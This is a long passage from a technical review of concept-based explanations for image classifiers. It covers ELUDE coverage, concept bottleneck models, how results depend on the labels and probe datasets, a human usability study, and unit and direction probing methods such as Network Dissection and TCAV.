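To find out what a direction encodes, Ramaswamy and colleagues looked at the images with the highest and lowest values along it. With one or two directions, they saw no clear theme. With four, one direction had castle-like buildings at its high end and another had people eating at its low end. With eight, they saw themes such as golf courses. People have words for all of these, so at least part of the remainder seems to be nameable attributes that nobody labelled.

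This evidence is weak, because it rests on the researchers' impressions of a few extreme images. Some themes are also just narrower versions of the category being predicted. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that the images with the highest added scores for indoor cultural places often showed one type of place, such as a gallery. A label for "gallery" would raise coverage without showing how the network recognises one.

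They also used Grad-CAM, a method that marks the regions of an image that most influence a class score. They kept the top quarter of each heatmap and measured its overlap with the outlines of labelled objects, as the shared area divided by the combined area. The overlap averaged 8.8% for the original network and 6.5% for the added directions, and the original network had the higher overlap on 21 of the 29 attributes. The exceptions were mostly backgrounds such as walls and sky. This suggests that the added directions respond less to labelled objects and more to their surroundings. Both percentages are low partly because the marked area is always a quarter of the image. An object that fills 2% of the image and lies entirely within that area has an overlap of only 8%.

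If the added directions summarise something general about the features, they should also help to explain other output layers that use those features. To test this, Ramaswamy and colleagues split the 365-scene output into 16 smaller classifiers, each choosing among the scenes of one category. They dropped two that gave nearly the same answer for every image. For the other 14 they fitted

$$\min_{U,\,V_1,\dots,V_{14}} \sum_{j=1}^{14} \sum_i \mathrm{CE}\big(\hat{y}_i^{\,j},\; \hat{W}_{A,j}^\top A(x_i) + V_j^\top U f(x_i)\big),$$

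where $\hat{y}_i^{\,j}$ is the answer of classifier $j$. Each classifier has its own attribute weights and its own $V_j$, but all of them share the directions in $U$.

Directions fitted separately for each classifier worked best. Directions taken from the 16-category experiment did worse than these, but clearly better than random ones. When Ramaswamy and colleagues fitted 64 shared directions on only three classifiers, these explained all 14 about as well as 16 directions fitted on all of them. This is a fairly easy test of generality, because the 14 classifiers are parts of one output layer and the network learned its features for all of them at once. A new task, such as judging the age of a building, would be a harder test.

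### Bottlenecks built on a frozen network

A second way to study a standard network is to keep its features fixed and put a layer of named concepts between them and a new output layer. If the rebuilt model classifies almost as well as the original, the named concepts may contain most of the information the original needs to classify images.

*Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) traces the history of this approach. In 2023, Yuksekgonul and colleagues introduced post-hoc CBMs. For each concept, they collected example images, found the direction in the frozen features that separates these from other images, and used an image's position along that direction as its concept score. In the same year, Oikarinen and colleagues presented label-free CBMs, which don't require anyone to label attributes by hand. A language model proposes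 the concepts, and CLIP, a model trained on images with captions, estimates how well each concept fits each image.

The scores in such a model may not measure the attributes they are named after. Schmalwasser and colleagues describe two causes. First, a direction learned from one collection of photographs can fail on another where the same attribute looks different. Second, automatic labels can be systematically wrong, for example by always marking sky and clouds together. Random labelling mistakes can cancel out in training, but systematic ones change what the score measures.

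The number of concepts matters too, because a large enough set can preserve the network's features regardless of what the concepts mean. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (Bénard, Arfib and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that a post-hoc CBM used about 500 non-zero weights for the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. That is roughly 50 concepts per class, too many for a person to check easily.

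De Santis and colleagues take the concepts from the network itself, in a design they call the Mechanistic CBM. They first train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites the feature vector $a$ as a list $h$ of mostly zeros and then rebuilds the features from it:

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_E^\top (a - b_D) + b_E\big), \qquad \hat{a} = W_D^\top h + b_D .$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The units in $h$ have no names at this stage. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the size of $h$, so that only a few units are active for any image. On the CUB birds, fewer than 8 of the 512 units are active on average, and the rebuilt features recover 98.4% of the network's accuracy.

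GPT-4.1, a model that handles both images and text, then receives ten images that strongly activate a unit and ten that do not, and proposes a name. Because the name is only a guess about what the unit detects, De Santis and colleagues have GPT-4.1 mark the named concept as present or absent in up to 1,000 images, and train a new layer to predict those marks from the frozen features. This layer, rather than the original units, serves as the bottleneck, and a linear layer on top predicts the class. For birds, the procedure produced 278 concepts.

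A fair comparison of models controls how many concepts a decision uses. Concept $k$ contributes $u_{k,r} = |g_k W_{k,r}|$ to the score of class $r$, where $g_k$ is the concept score and $W_{k,r}$ its weight. The measure is the smallest number of concepts whose contributions add up to at least 95% of the total, averaged over all images and classes. For one photograph of a great grey shrike, the five largest contributions were 4.64 for a black mask across the eyes, 1.75 for a grey body with white underparts, 1.60 for white wingbars, 0.30 for a dark cap and 0.23 for black wings on a light grey body. The rest came to about zero. The first three make up 93.8% of the total and the first four 97.3%, so the count for this image is four.

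The table gives accuracy in per cent. The original network is a ResNet18 for birds and a ResNet50 for the other two datasets.

| Model | Birds (CUB, 200 species) | Skin lesions (ISIC2018, 7 types) | General photographs (ImageNet, 1,000 classes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 76.67 | 79.37 | 76.15 |
| Mechanistic CBM, 5 concepts per decision | 73.70 | 72.75 | 72.18 |
| Label-free CBM, 5 concepts per decision | 58.08 | 61.44 | 62.20 |

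On birds, the Mechanistic CBM loses 3.0 points and the label-free CBM loses 18.6. Both use the same frozen network and the same number of concepts per decision, so much of the difference must come from which concepts they use and how they learn them. This fits the idea that part of ELUDE's remainder is attributes missing from the list. It doesn't show how large that part is, because a CBM computes its scores from the network's own features, and these scores can carry more information than an annotator's yes-or-no labels.

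De Santis and colleagues also replaced the bird concepts with meaningless phrases such as "bird pizza" and repeated the annotation and training. With ten or more concepts per decision, the meaningless phrases did about as well as the real ones. The real concepts did better with three to five per decision, so accuracy with five concepts is stronger evidence than accuracy with 30.

Even that figure depends on the model that names and labels the concepts. When De Santis and colleagues used an open-source model in place of GPT-4.1, accuracy at five concepts fell to 71.40% on birds and to 56.76% on ImageNet. The frozen network was the same in both cases, so the 15-point drop on ImageNet comes from worse names and labels. GPT-4.1 is also far from perfect. In a separate check, its answers agreed with CUB's noisy human labels in 69.5% of cases.

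### Equal accuracy and equal predictions

None of the accuracies in the table is a coverage figure, but together they limit how often two models can agree. Suppose the original network has accuracy $a$ and the rebuilt model has accuracy $b$. The share $m$ of images on which they give the same answer then satisfies

$$a + b - 1 \;\leq\; m \;\leq\; 1 - |a - b| .$$

The lower limit holds because both models must be right, and so agree, on at least a fraction $a + b - 1$ of the images. The upper limit holds because the models must disagree wherever exactly one of them is right, which happens on at least a fraction $|a - b|$ of the images.

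For birds, the original network is 76.67% accurate and the Mechanistic CBM is 73.70% accurate, so their predictions could agree on anywhere from 50.4% to 97.0% of images. For the label-free CBM, the range is 34.8% to 81.4%. The Mechanistic CBM probably agrees with the original more often, but the accuracies alone cannot prove it because the ranges overlap.

This uncertainty matters because De Santis and colleagues trained the last layer of their model on the true classes, not on the original network's answers. If the original mistakes a crow for a raven and the rebuilt model correctly answers "crow", accuracy goes up but agreement goes down. Such a model can replace the network well without explaining its mistakes. De Santis and colleagues report accuracy but not agreement, although counting matching answers would require no further training.

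### Newer networks

A limited search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that measures how many of a newer standard network's predictions can be reproduced from human attribute labels. One of the closest papers, *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2025), proposes a test of how closely a simple linear model reproduces all of a network's class scores, but the concepts it uses come from automatic discovery methods, not human labels.

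Sammani, Fischer and Deligiannis (2025) conducted the widest survey of newer networks in *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models*. They converted 40 frozen classifiers, including recent convolutional networks and transformers, into bottlenecks over the 20,000 most common English words. For each class, they removed its name, its synonyms and closely related terms. A small added network maps image features into the space of a text encoder, which represents words as vectors. They trained this network to match the original classifier's probabilities, without using the true class labels, so their method imitates the original more closely than the Mechanistic CBM does.

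The losses in accuracy were small. On ImageNet, ResNet50 went from 76.1% to 73.9%, and ConvNeXtV2, a more recent convolutional network, from 87.5% to 86.4%. But the mathematics of the method makes good accuracy likely whatever the words mean. Let $\tilde{f}$ be the translated image features, and let the rows of $C$ and $U$ be the vectors for the words and the class names. The class scores are

$$S = (\tilde{f}\, C^\top)(C\, U^\top) = \tilde{f}\,(C^\top C)\, U^\top .$$

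As Sammani and colleagues point out, if $C^\top C$ is the identity matrix, the words have no effect and the translated classifier remains unchanged. If the words are replaced with $Z$ random unit vectors in $m$ dimensions, and $Z$ is much larger than $m$, then $C^\top C$ is close to $Z/m$ times the identity. That multiplies every class score by about the same number, so the predicted class would rarely change.

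The words may also describe only the predicted class, not the image. The translation network learned from class names alone, and a text encoder places "goldfish" near words such as "orange" and "freshwater". A photograph classified as a goldfish may therefore score high for "freshwater" even if the classifier never responded to water. In one example from Sammani and colleagues, the top concept for an image of a dumbbell was an arm lifting at the side. They connect this to a known bias in the training photographs, many of which include an arm, but the association between dumbbells and lifting in ordinary language could produce the same result.

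Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *ANYBOTTLE*, choose concepts specifically to reduce disagreement with an existing classifier, which they call the teacher. In each round they fit the teacher's outputs $Y_T$ from the concepts chosen so far, compute the residual $R$, and add a concept that accounts for more of it. They track progress by the explained variance,

$$\mathrm{EV} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{var}(R)}{\mathrm{var}(Y_T)},$$

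which is closer to coverage than accuracy is, because it measures how well the concepts reproduce the teacher's outputs. However, the features come from a model based on CLIP, so the teacher is not a standard network, and the main results are again differences in accuracy. On a set of ten everyday classes, 34 concepts were enough to match the teacher's accuracy. On photographs of 102 kinds of flower, a model with 166 concepts was 1.1 points more accurate than its teacher, which it could only achieve by giving different answers on some of the images.

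## How far do the figures depend on the labels, the images and the form of the explanation?

A coverage figure describes a network in combination with a particular set of labels, set of photographs and form of explanation. The same network can have a different figure if any of these three changes.

### Labels, probabilities or scores

*ELUDE* describes each photograph with yes-or-no labels from human annotators, while other methods use numbers computed from the network's own features. To compare these options, Ramaswamy and colleagues developed UFO, which treats most earlier methods as special cases. They applied it to ResNet18 scene networks, again with ADE20K as the probe dataset.

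An explanation in UFO selects $K$ attributes, gives each one a value for every image $x$, and combines the values $u(x)$ into class scores with a linear function $h$. The values take one of three forms:

$$u(x) = A(x), \qquad u(x) = \sigma(V f(x)) \qquad \text{or} \qquad u(x) = V f(x) .$$

The first is the list of human labels. The second and third are probabilities and continuous scores, which a trained matrix $V$ reads off the network's features $f(x)$. The explanation also has one of two targets. It tries to match either all of the network's class scores $F(x)$ or only the predicted class $\hat{y}(x)$:

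$$L_{\text{scores}} = \sum_x \lVert F(x) - h(u(x)) \rVert, \qquad L_{\text{class}} = \sum_x \mathrm{CE}\big(\hat{y}(x),\, h(u(x))\big) .$$

Training minimises $\lambda_1 L_{\text{mimic}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{align}}$, where $L_{\text{mimic}}$ is one of the two errors above and $L_{\text{align}}$ is the cross-entropy between the attribute values and the human labels. The second term ensures that the value for "bed" continues to represent beds. ELUDE combines human labels with the predicted class, while a CBM corresponds to combining continuous scores with all class scores.

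The table shows the average distance between the explanation's class scores and the network's, so a lower number means a closer match. The explanations use 16 attributes for the indoor–outdoor network and 32 for the 16-category network.

| Attribute values | Indoor–outdoor, matching all scores | Indoor–outdoor, matching the class | 16 categories, matching all scores | 16 categories, matching the class |
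|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 4.20 | 7.13 | 2.95 | 12.59 |
| Probabilities | 6.79 | 5.00 | 2.54 | 7.81 |
| Continuous scores | 0.93 | 15.08 | 1.26 | 9.81 |

For the 20 most common of the 365 scenes, switching from labels to continuous scores reduces the distance from 4.12 to 2.20 when the explanation must match all scores, and from 60.43 to 23.80 when it must match only the class. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that explanations become less faithful as they become easier to understand. They assume that people find yes-or-no values easiest. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* calls this trade-off inevitable. The trade-off appears in five of the six comparisons between labels and continuous scores. The exception is the indoor–outdoor network when the explanation must match only the class, where continuous scores did worst.

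These distances cannot be converted into coverage. Two lists of probabilities can never be more than $\sqrt{2}$ apart, so a distance of 60.43 must refer to raw class scores or some other unbounded quantity. Raw scores can be far apart and still give the same class. Suppose a network scores "indoor" 3 and "outdoor" 1. An explanation with scores of 9 and 3 is 6.3 away and agrees with the network, while one with scores of 1.9 and 2.1 is only 1.6 away and disagrees. An explanation that learned only from predicted classes was not trained to match the size of the scores, which may account for many of the large distances in the table.

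Continuous scores have an advantage over human labels that has little to do with attributes. Ignoring constants, the network's last layer computes $F(x) = W f(x)$. If $K$ is at least the number of classes, training could set the first rows of $V$ equal to $W$ and let $h$ pass the resulting scores through. The explanation would then match the network perfectly, but with class scores in place of attributes such as "bed" and "sink". Only the alignment term works against this, and Ramaswamy and colleagues chose its weight by how well the explanation reproduced the network. They acknowledge that values computed from features may include other information, even from unlabelled attributes. Training cannot add such information to human labels, so a lower match with labels can be better evidence about attributes than a higher match with scores.

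The form of the explanation also affects which attributes appear in it. For each scene, Ramaswamy and colleagues listed the ten attributes with the largest weights under each of the six settings. Two lists typically had one attribute in common when the explanation covered the 16 categories or individual scenes, and two when it covered indoor against outdoor. With human labels, the top three attributes for "bedroom" were bed, building and pillow when the explanation matched all scores, but cap, buffet and saucepan when it matched only the class.

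This disagreement arises partly because Ramaswamy and colleagues removed strongly correlated attributes before fitting, separately for labels, probabilities and scores, so the lists draw on different candidates. That cannot explain the bedroom example, in which both explanations use labels. Ranking by weight might explain it, because a weight affects the prediction only when its attribute is present. A large negative weight on "saucepan" would put it near the top of the list even if saucepans appear in very few photographs.

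How often an attribute occurs also limits what its label can contribute. If a share $p$ of the images show the attribute, its label carries at most

$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p) \log_2 (1-p)$$

bits of information about the network's answer. That is 1 bit for an attribute in half of the images and 0.08 bits for one in a hundred. Explanations based on labels did tend to select attributes that were more common, larger in the picture and easier to learn. Continuous scores are less restricted, because a score for "saucepan" varies even among images without a saucepan. Ramaswamy and colleagues also compared UFO's choices with ELUDE's for the 16 categories. The two methods agreed more on categories that ADE20K contains often, so the attribute lists for rare categories deserve less trust.

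### A second set of photographs

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, explained the same network with two different probe datasets. The network was a ResNet18 trained on Places365, and the datasets were the 19,733 images of ADE20K and 10,103 images from Pascal, which also has labelled objects and parts. One of their methods was essentially the first step of ELUDE.

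The two explanations of the same network often had little in common. For ice hockey arenas, the attributes with the largest weights were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard on ADE20K, but plaything and road on Pascal. For cornfields, the Pascal explanation included tyre and dog. For bedrooms, bed came first in both explanations.

Differences between the photographs probably explain much of this. Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal images and 0.5% of ADE20K images. Bedroom images in ADE20K usually show the whole room, while those in Pascal tend to show a person or an animal asleep on a bed, with little of the room visible. If dogs often appear in the cornfield images of one collection, "dog" can help to predict the answer "cornfield" there.

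Methods that examine the inside of the network were no more stable. NetDissect names individual filters after the attributes they respond to. Ramaswamy and colleagues compared the names of 123 filters and found that about half differed radically between the datasets (60 according to the main text, 69 according to the appendix). For example, one filter was labelled a pool table detector on ADE20K and a horse detector on Pascal. Few of these differences seem to arise from filters that respond to two attributes at once, since only 7 of the 69 filters in the appendix responded strongly to both of the attributes they were named after.

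They also trained linear probes for 32 attributes on each dataset and compared the directions these probes found in feature space. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was about 0.08. Two random directions in the network's 512-dimensional feature space usually have a cosine similarity within about 0.04 of zero, so the pairs were only slightly more alike than chance. Yet the probes worked well, with an average AUC of 92.0% on ADE20K and 88.1% on Pascal. AUC is the probability that a probe scores a random image with the attribute higher than a random image without it.

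Two accurate probes for the same attribute can point in different directions because different features can respond to that attribute. If two filters both respond to sofas, one probe may put all its weight on the first filter and another may put all its weight on the second. Both probes detect sofas, but their directions are perpendicular. A new probe dataset can therefore change the explained share in any method that divides a network's weights among attribute directions, because it can change those directions.

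The ceiling depends on the images too. For the full set of 365 scenes, a new last layer matched 75.7% of the network's predictions when fitted on ADE20K and 63.7% when fitted on Pascal. Ramaswamy and colleagues take this as a sign that ADE20K is more similar to the network's training data. The number of images may also matter, because the ADE20K layer was fitted on nearly twice as many. For a CBM on bird photographs, a new last layer matched 89.3% of predictions. This was probably easier because the photographs came from the same collection as the CBM's training images and the layer used only 112 attribute scores instead of 512 features.

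Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a probe dataset that resembles the training data. Few labelled datasets exist, so researchers often can't follow this advice. An easier precaution is to repeat the analysis on a second dataset and trust only the attributes that appear in both explanations.

### Attributes that are harder to recognise than classes

An explanation such as "the network answered 'bathroom' because of the toilet" suggests that the network can recognise toilets. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested whether attributes are easier to learn than the classes they explain. For each attribute, they fitted a linear model to features from a ResNet18 trained on general photographs.

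Their measure builds on precision, the share of a detector's positive answers that are correct. If a share $\pi$ of the images show the attribute, and the detector responds to a share $T$ of those and a share $F$ of the rest, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi T}{\pi T + (1-\pi) F} .$$

Average precision summarises this over all thresholds. Because precision depends heavily on $\pi$, Ramaswamy and colleagues used a normalised version that treats every attribute as if it were as rare as a single class (1 in 365 for scenes and 1 in 200 for birds).

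On this measure, the median was 7.6% for the attributes in the scene experiments and 37.5% for the scene classes. The gap was wider for birds, at 2.3% for attributes and 65.9% for species. They also compared ten scenes with the five attributes that had the largest coefficients in Zhou and colleagues' explanation of each. Every scene had at least one attribute that was harder to learn than the scene, and for bathrooms and kitchens all five were. For example, "bathroom" scored 43.3%, "toilet" 39.9% and "shower" 18.8%.

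Detectors with low percentages may still be useful, because precision depends on how common the attribute is. Suppose a detector finds 80% of the birds with red wings and wrongly flags 1% of the others. Its precision is 81% if 5% of the birds have red wings, but 29% at the assumed rate of 1 in 200. The bird comparison is also uneven, because the species scores come from a CBM trained on birds and the attribute scores come from a network that was not trained on them.

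Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that an explanation can be correct only if its attributes are easy to learn, and they recommend using only attributes that are easier to learn than the class. This is too strict as a test of what a network uses, because a network can combine several hard attributes to recognise an easier class. Suppose five signs are always present in bathrooms and always absent elsewhere, and a network detects each with 80% accuracy, making independent errors. If it uses only these signs and goes with the majority, it recognises bathrooms with 94% accuracy, although each sign is harder to detect than the class. When an attribute is hard to learn, the network may be relying on something that accompanies it, but the difficulty alone does not prove this.

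### How many attributes a person can use

Coverage is calculated from the given labels, but a person using the explanation has to look at the photograph and decide which attributes are present. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this with 125 participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks.

Participants in three groups saw a photograph and a list of 8, 16 or 32 attributes, and ticked those they could see. The screen added up the weights of the ticked attributes for each of four possible scenes, and the participant guessed which scene the network had predicted. A fourth group saw ten example photographs of each scene instead of attributes. The researchers chose photographs for which ticking the correct attributes always gave the network's answer the highest score, so it was possible to get every answer right.

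| Explanation | Attributes present that people found | Correct guesses of the network's answer | Median time per photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 attributes | 71.7% | 64.8% | 17.4 s |
| 16 attributes | 61.0% | 63.2% | 27.5 s |
| 32 attributes | 56.8% | 63.6% | 46.2 s |
| Example photographs | – | 60.0% | 11.6 s |

For the attribute groups, a guess counted as correct if the scene that scored highest on the participant's ticks was the network's answer. People overlooked many attributes, so the wrong scene often scored highest. In practice, people may therefore predict a network much less well than its coverage suggests. Attributes also had no clear advantage over example photographs. The group with 32 attributes had 50 people, the other three had 25 each, and results varied widely from person to person. The difference of 4.8 points between 8 attributes and examples therefore has a standard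 error of about 7.7 points.

Ramaswamy and colleagues set the upper limit at 32 attributes, mostly because of what people preferred. Participants saw how explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 attributes trade simplicity against correctness, and picked the one they liked best. 82% picked 8, 16 or 32, and 6% picked 64. But participants guessed about as well with 32 attributes as with 8, and nobody tested the guessing task with 64. The limit is therefore a reasonable guideline for explanations aimed at the public, but not a measured limit of human ability. Engineers debugging a network might accept longer lists. ELUDE's explanation of 16 scene categories uses 29 attributes, just within the limit, while the usual bird benchmark has 112, far above it.

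### Two sets of labels for the same birds

Researchers running bird experiments must also choose between CUB's per-image labels and the class-level labels of Koh and colleagues. Saralajew and colleagues found that the two sets agree 82% of the time, so they differ on about 20 of the 112 attributes per photograph on average.

Poor labelling by unsure workers explains little of this. When Saralajew and colleagues kept only the labels workers had rated "definitely", which left about 55% of the pairs, agreement rose only to about 84%.

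An agreement of 82% is also less impressive than it sounds, because agreement can't fall below 50% even if workers tick boxes at random. If a share $q$ of a species' photographs have the label "black wings", the vote gives all of them the more common value, so the two sets of labels agree on a share $\max(q,\, 1-q)$ of those photographs.

Saralajew and colleagues identify two causes of disagreement besides the variation within a species that the vote erases. Some attributes are hidden, such as the legs of a swimming bird, and workers make mistakes, such as describing a bird's tail when the photograph shows only its head.

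In about 65% of the disagreements, the worker saw the attribute but the class-level label marks it as absent. Variation within a species or hidden parts can cause this. If a tail pattern is visible in only 40% of a species' photographs, the vote marks it as absent from all of them, including those where the worker saw it clearly.

### Scoring perfectly by recognising the species

Because class-level labels depend only on the species, a model that recognises species $y$ can look up its list of 112 labels, $m(y)$, and get every attribute right. If it names the right species for a share $a$ of the photographs, and if the species it confuses have a share $s$ of their labels in common, its attribute accuracy is

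$$a + (1-a)\,s .$$

In tests by Saralajew and colleagues, a joint CBM trained on class-level labels predicted 72.6% of species and 94.8% of attribute labels correctly. A lookup model, which identifies the species and then looks up its labels, would also reach 94.8% with the same species accuracy if the species it confuses share 81% of their labels, which is plausible for birds that look alike. This doesn't prove that the CBM works this way, but it means that the 94.8% is not evidence against it.

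A model that detected exactly what the worker saw in each photograph would differ from the class-level list on about 20 attributes, so it would score only about 82% on the same test. It might also be worse at naming species. Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, found that a single wrongly predicted attribute raised a CBM's species error by 25%. Class-level labels therefore reward a model for predicting what is typical of the species, even when the photograph shows something else.

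The same labels would also make coverage almost meaningless. Consider a linear model that takes a list of labels $c$ and scores each species by

$$s_y(c) = \sum_{j=1}^{112} \big(2 m_j(y) - 1\big)\big(2 c_j - 1\big) .$$

Each term is $+1$ if the label matches the species' list and $-1$ if it doesn't, so the score is highest for the species whose list is exactly $c$. As long as no two species share a list, this model predicts the correct species for every photograph, and so reproduces every correct prediction of any network. A network with 80% accuracy would have a coverage of at least 80%, even if it used only the background. A penalty on the weights would lower the coverage figure, but the figure still wouldn't show that the network uses attributes.

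*Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) still uses class-level labels for CUB and for AwA2, a collection of animal photographs with 85 attributes.

### What the 37.5% figure means

Per-image labels do not allow this shortcut, because two photographs of the same species can have different labels. Saralajew and colleagues used these labels to test how well the attributes predict the species. They trained three kinds of model on the per-image labels of the 112 attributes, without the photographs, and tested them on the labels of new images. The best, a small neural network, identified the species correctly for 37.5% of the images. Random guessing would give 0.5%, and many published CBMs exceed 70%.

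More flexible models helped only a little. When Saralajew and colleagues left out labels that workers had marked as not observable, a linear model reached 32.5% and the small network again reached 37.5%. Keeping only the "definitely" labels made predictions worse, because it removed too much information along with the noise.

Saralajew and colleagues treat 37.5% as a reference point, but a model that uses only the named attributes could exceed it for several reasons. The labels contain one worker's mistakes, so a model that detects the real attributes more reliably would have better information about the species. Yes-or-no labels also discard detail. Two birds may both have "red" bellies, one scarlet and one rust-coloured, and a continuous score for "red belly" could separate them while responding only to the belly. Finally, the training set has 4,796 photographs, about 24 per species, and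 more examples might improve the result even with the same kind of labels.

A CBM with 72% accuracy is therefore not necessarily using information beyond the named attributes, but the gap is wide enough to need an explanation. To look for one, Saralajew and colleagues tested what else the attribute scores contain and whether they change when the relevant body part is hidden.

The 37.5% also helps in interpreting coverage. A bird classifier that was always right would predict the true species, so its coverage would equal the accuracy with which the labels predict the species. With these per-image labels and models, that is at most 37.5%, even if the classifier relies entirely on attributes. Whether ELUDE's coverage figures for its two bird models, 29.4% and 26.6%, are low therefore depends on how much coverage the labels could achieve for any accurate classifier.

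### What to ask of a coverage figure

The meaning of a coverage figure depends on the kind of labels used to compute it. With class-level labels, high coverage may reflect little more than the network's accuracy. With per-image labels, it helps to know how well the same labels predict the true classes. Saralajew and colleagues recommend publishing this number next to the accuracy of any CBM, and it would be just as useful next to coverage. If the attribute values come from the network's own features, the reader should look for a control with random directions or meaningless names.

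A figure is hard to interpret without the highest achievable score and the score from guessing on the same photographs. A result from a second probe dataset shows whether the figure holds more widely. If people are supposed to use the explanation, it also matters how many attributes it has and whether anyone has tested it with people who had to find the attributes themselves.

ELUDE's coverage for 16 scene categories is 46.2%, against a ceiling of 78.0%. The explanation uses 29 attributes, and the labels describe individual images. The most useful additional figure would be how accurately the same labels predict the true category. If that were also about 46%, the low coverage could be due to the labels alone. If the labels predicted the true category much better than they predict the network's answers, the network's mistakes would have to depend on something the labels leave out.

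## Do standard networks represent attributes they were never taught?

Coverage compares attribute labels with a network's answers, so even perfect coverage doesn't show that anything inside the network corresponds to a bed or a red wing. Researchers have searched networks' internal values, either one unit at a time or along directions that combine many units, and found many attributes in networks that were never trained on attribute labels. Linear probes on a standard network predict attributes less accurately than a CBM does, but the size of the gap seems to depend on which layer the probe reads.

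### Single units

Each unit in a convolutional layer produces a map of how strongly it responds at each position in an image. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, compared these maps with image regions that carry labels for objects, parts, materials, textures or colours. For each unit $k$, they chose a threshold that its response exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in the dataset. Let $M_k(x)$ be the region of image $x$ above this threshold and $L_c(x)$ the region labelled with attribute $c$. The matching score is the shared area divided by the combined area, both summed over the images:

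$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|} .$$

The unit gets the name of its best-matching attribute if the score is above 0.04. This threshold is lenient. Suppose a unit is active on 5,000 pixels, lamps cover 20,000, and 2,000 pixels are in both regions. The score is 2,000/23,000, or about 0.087, so the unit counts as a lamp detector even though 60% of its active area lies outside the lamps. Bau and colleagues also showed the most active patches to human raters. For the units that people could interpret in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early scene and object classifier, the raters accepted 71% of the automatic names and 91% of names written by other people.

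Detectors for colours and textures dominated the lower layers, while detectors for objects and parts appeared mostly in the last layer. Networks trained on scenes had more detectors than networks trained on objects, perhaps because a scene contains many objects. A network trained to colour greyscale images developed almost no colour detectors. Bau and colleagues suggest that units come to represent whatever the training task requires.

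However, a network can contain an attribute without giving it a unit of its own. Bau and colleagues multiplied the 256 values in AlexNet's last convolutional layer by a random rotation $Q$, and the number of distinct attributes with a matching unit fell by 80%. Yet the rotation destroys no information. If $g$ is the rest of the network, then

$$g\big(Q^\top Q f(x)\big) = g(f(x)),$$

so the later layers can undo the rotation and give exactly the same answers. If one unit responds to beds and another to sinks, for example, a rotation by 45 degrees replaces them with a scaled sum and a scaled difference. Neither new unit detects beds, but the two together still contain everything the old ones did. The search also misses any attribute that the dataset has no label for, and as Ramaswamy and colleagues found, a unit's name can change with the dataset.

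### Directions

Searching for directions avoids the problem with rotations. If $v^\top f(x)$ measures an attribute using the original features, $(Qv)^\top Qf(x)$ measures it equally well using the rotated ones. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) defined an attribute by a set of example images, such as photographs of striped objects. They trained a linear classifier to separate the network's internal values for these images from its values for random images. The concept activation vector $v_C$ is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary between the two sets.

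They then asked how the score $h_k$ of class $k$ changes after a small step in this direction:

$$S_{C,k}(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{h_k(f(x) + \epsilon v_C) - h_k(f(x))}{\epsilon} = \nabla h_k(f(x)) \cdot v_C .$$

If $S_{C,k}(x)$ is positive for the concept "striped" and the class "zebra", moving the image's features towards "striped" raises its zebra score. TCAV is the share of a class's images for which $S_{C,k}(x)$ is positive.

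The TCAV score does not measure the size of a concept's effect. In a network whose last layer is linear, $h_k(f) = w_k^\top f + b_k$, so measuring at the final features gives $S_{C,k}(x) = w_k^\top v_C$ for every image. The TCAV score can then only be 0 or 1, however small the effect. This makes it less surprising that colour scored 1.0 in Goyal and colleagues' experiment with coloured bars, even though the network did not use colour.

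Even a random set of images produces a direction, so Kim and colleagues repeated the training, typically 500 times with different random images, and kept an attribute only if its scores differed significantly from 0.5. This excludes unstable directions, but a stable direction can still track something related to the attribute instead of the attribute itself. When they sorted pictures of stripes by a direction learned from photographs of chief executives, the top three were pinstripes, probably because the direction tracked suits and ties.

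Both methods are now mainly of historical interest, but later researchers have kept their basic ideas. The post-hoc CBMs of 2023 use concept activation vectors as their bottleneck, and De Santis and colleagues replaced individual network units with sparse autoencoder units.

### Probes on birds and x-rays

Koh and colleagues trained standard networks and CBMs on the same images, then fitted linear probes to the standard networks to predict the attributes that the CBMs had learned from labels.

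| Measure | Standard network with probes | CBMs |
|---|---|---|
| Birds: share of attribute labels predicted wrongly | 0.093 | 0.031–0.034 |
| Birds: average F1 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| Knee x-rays: root mean square error | 0.68 | about 0.53 |
| Knee x-rays: average correlation with the labels | 0.72 | 0.84 |

Most bird attributes are absent from most species, so a probe that always answered "absent" would have a fairly low error rate. F1 corrects for this by leaving correct "absent" answers out of the calculation:

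$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN},$$

where $TP$ counts the attributes found correctly, $FP$ the false alarms and $FN$ the misses. An F1 of 0.77 corresponds to about 60 mistakes for every 100 attributes found, and an F1 of 0.92 to about 17. These are approximations, because Koh and colleagues averaged F1 over the attributes.

The x-ray models predict how severe a patient's arthritis is. Their ten attributes are radiologists' grades for signs such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. Koh and colleagues scaled the grades so that always guessing the average would give an error of about 1. One minus the squared error is then roughly the share of the variation in the grades that a model explains, which is 54% for the probes and 72% for the CBMs. For the x-ray task, they tried probes on several layers and reported the best, which used the output of the last convolutional block.

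The x-ray result is the more convincing evidence of a gap, because two patients with equally severe arthritis can have different attribute labels. But severity still partly predicts the labels. Radiologists graded most of the signs only in patients who had arthritis in at least one knee at some point, and the dataset gives everyone else a zero, so a model that recognises a healthy knee can predict many zeros without looking for bone spurs. This probably helps both kinds of model, so it doesn't explain why the CBM does better.

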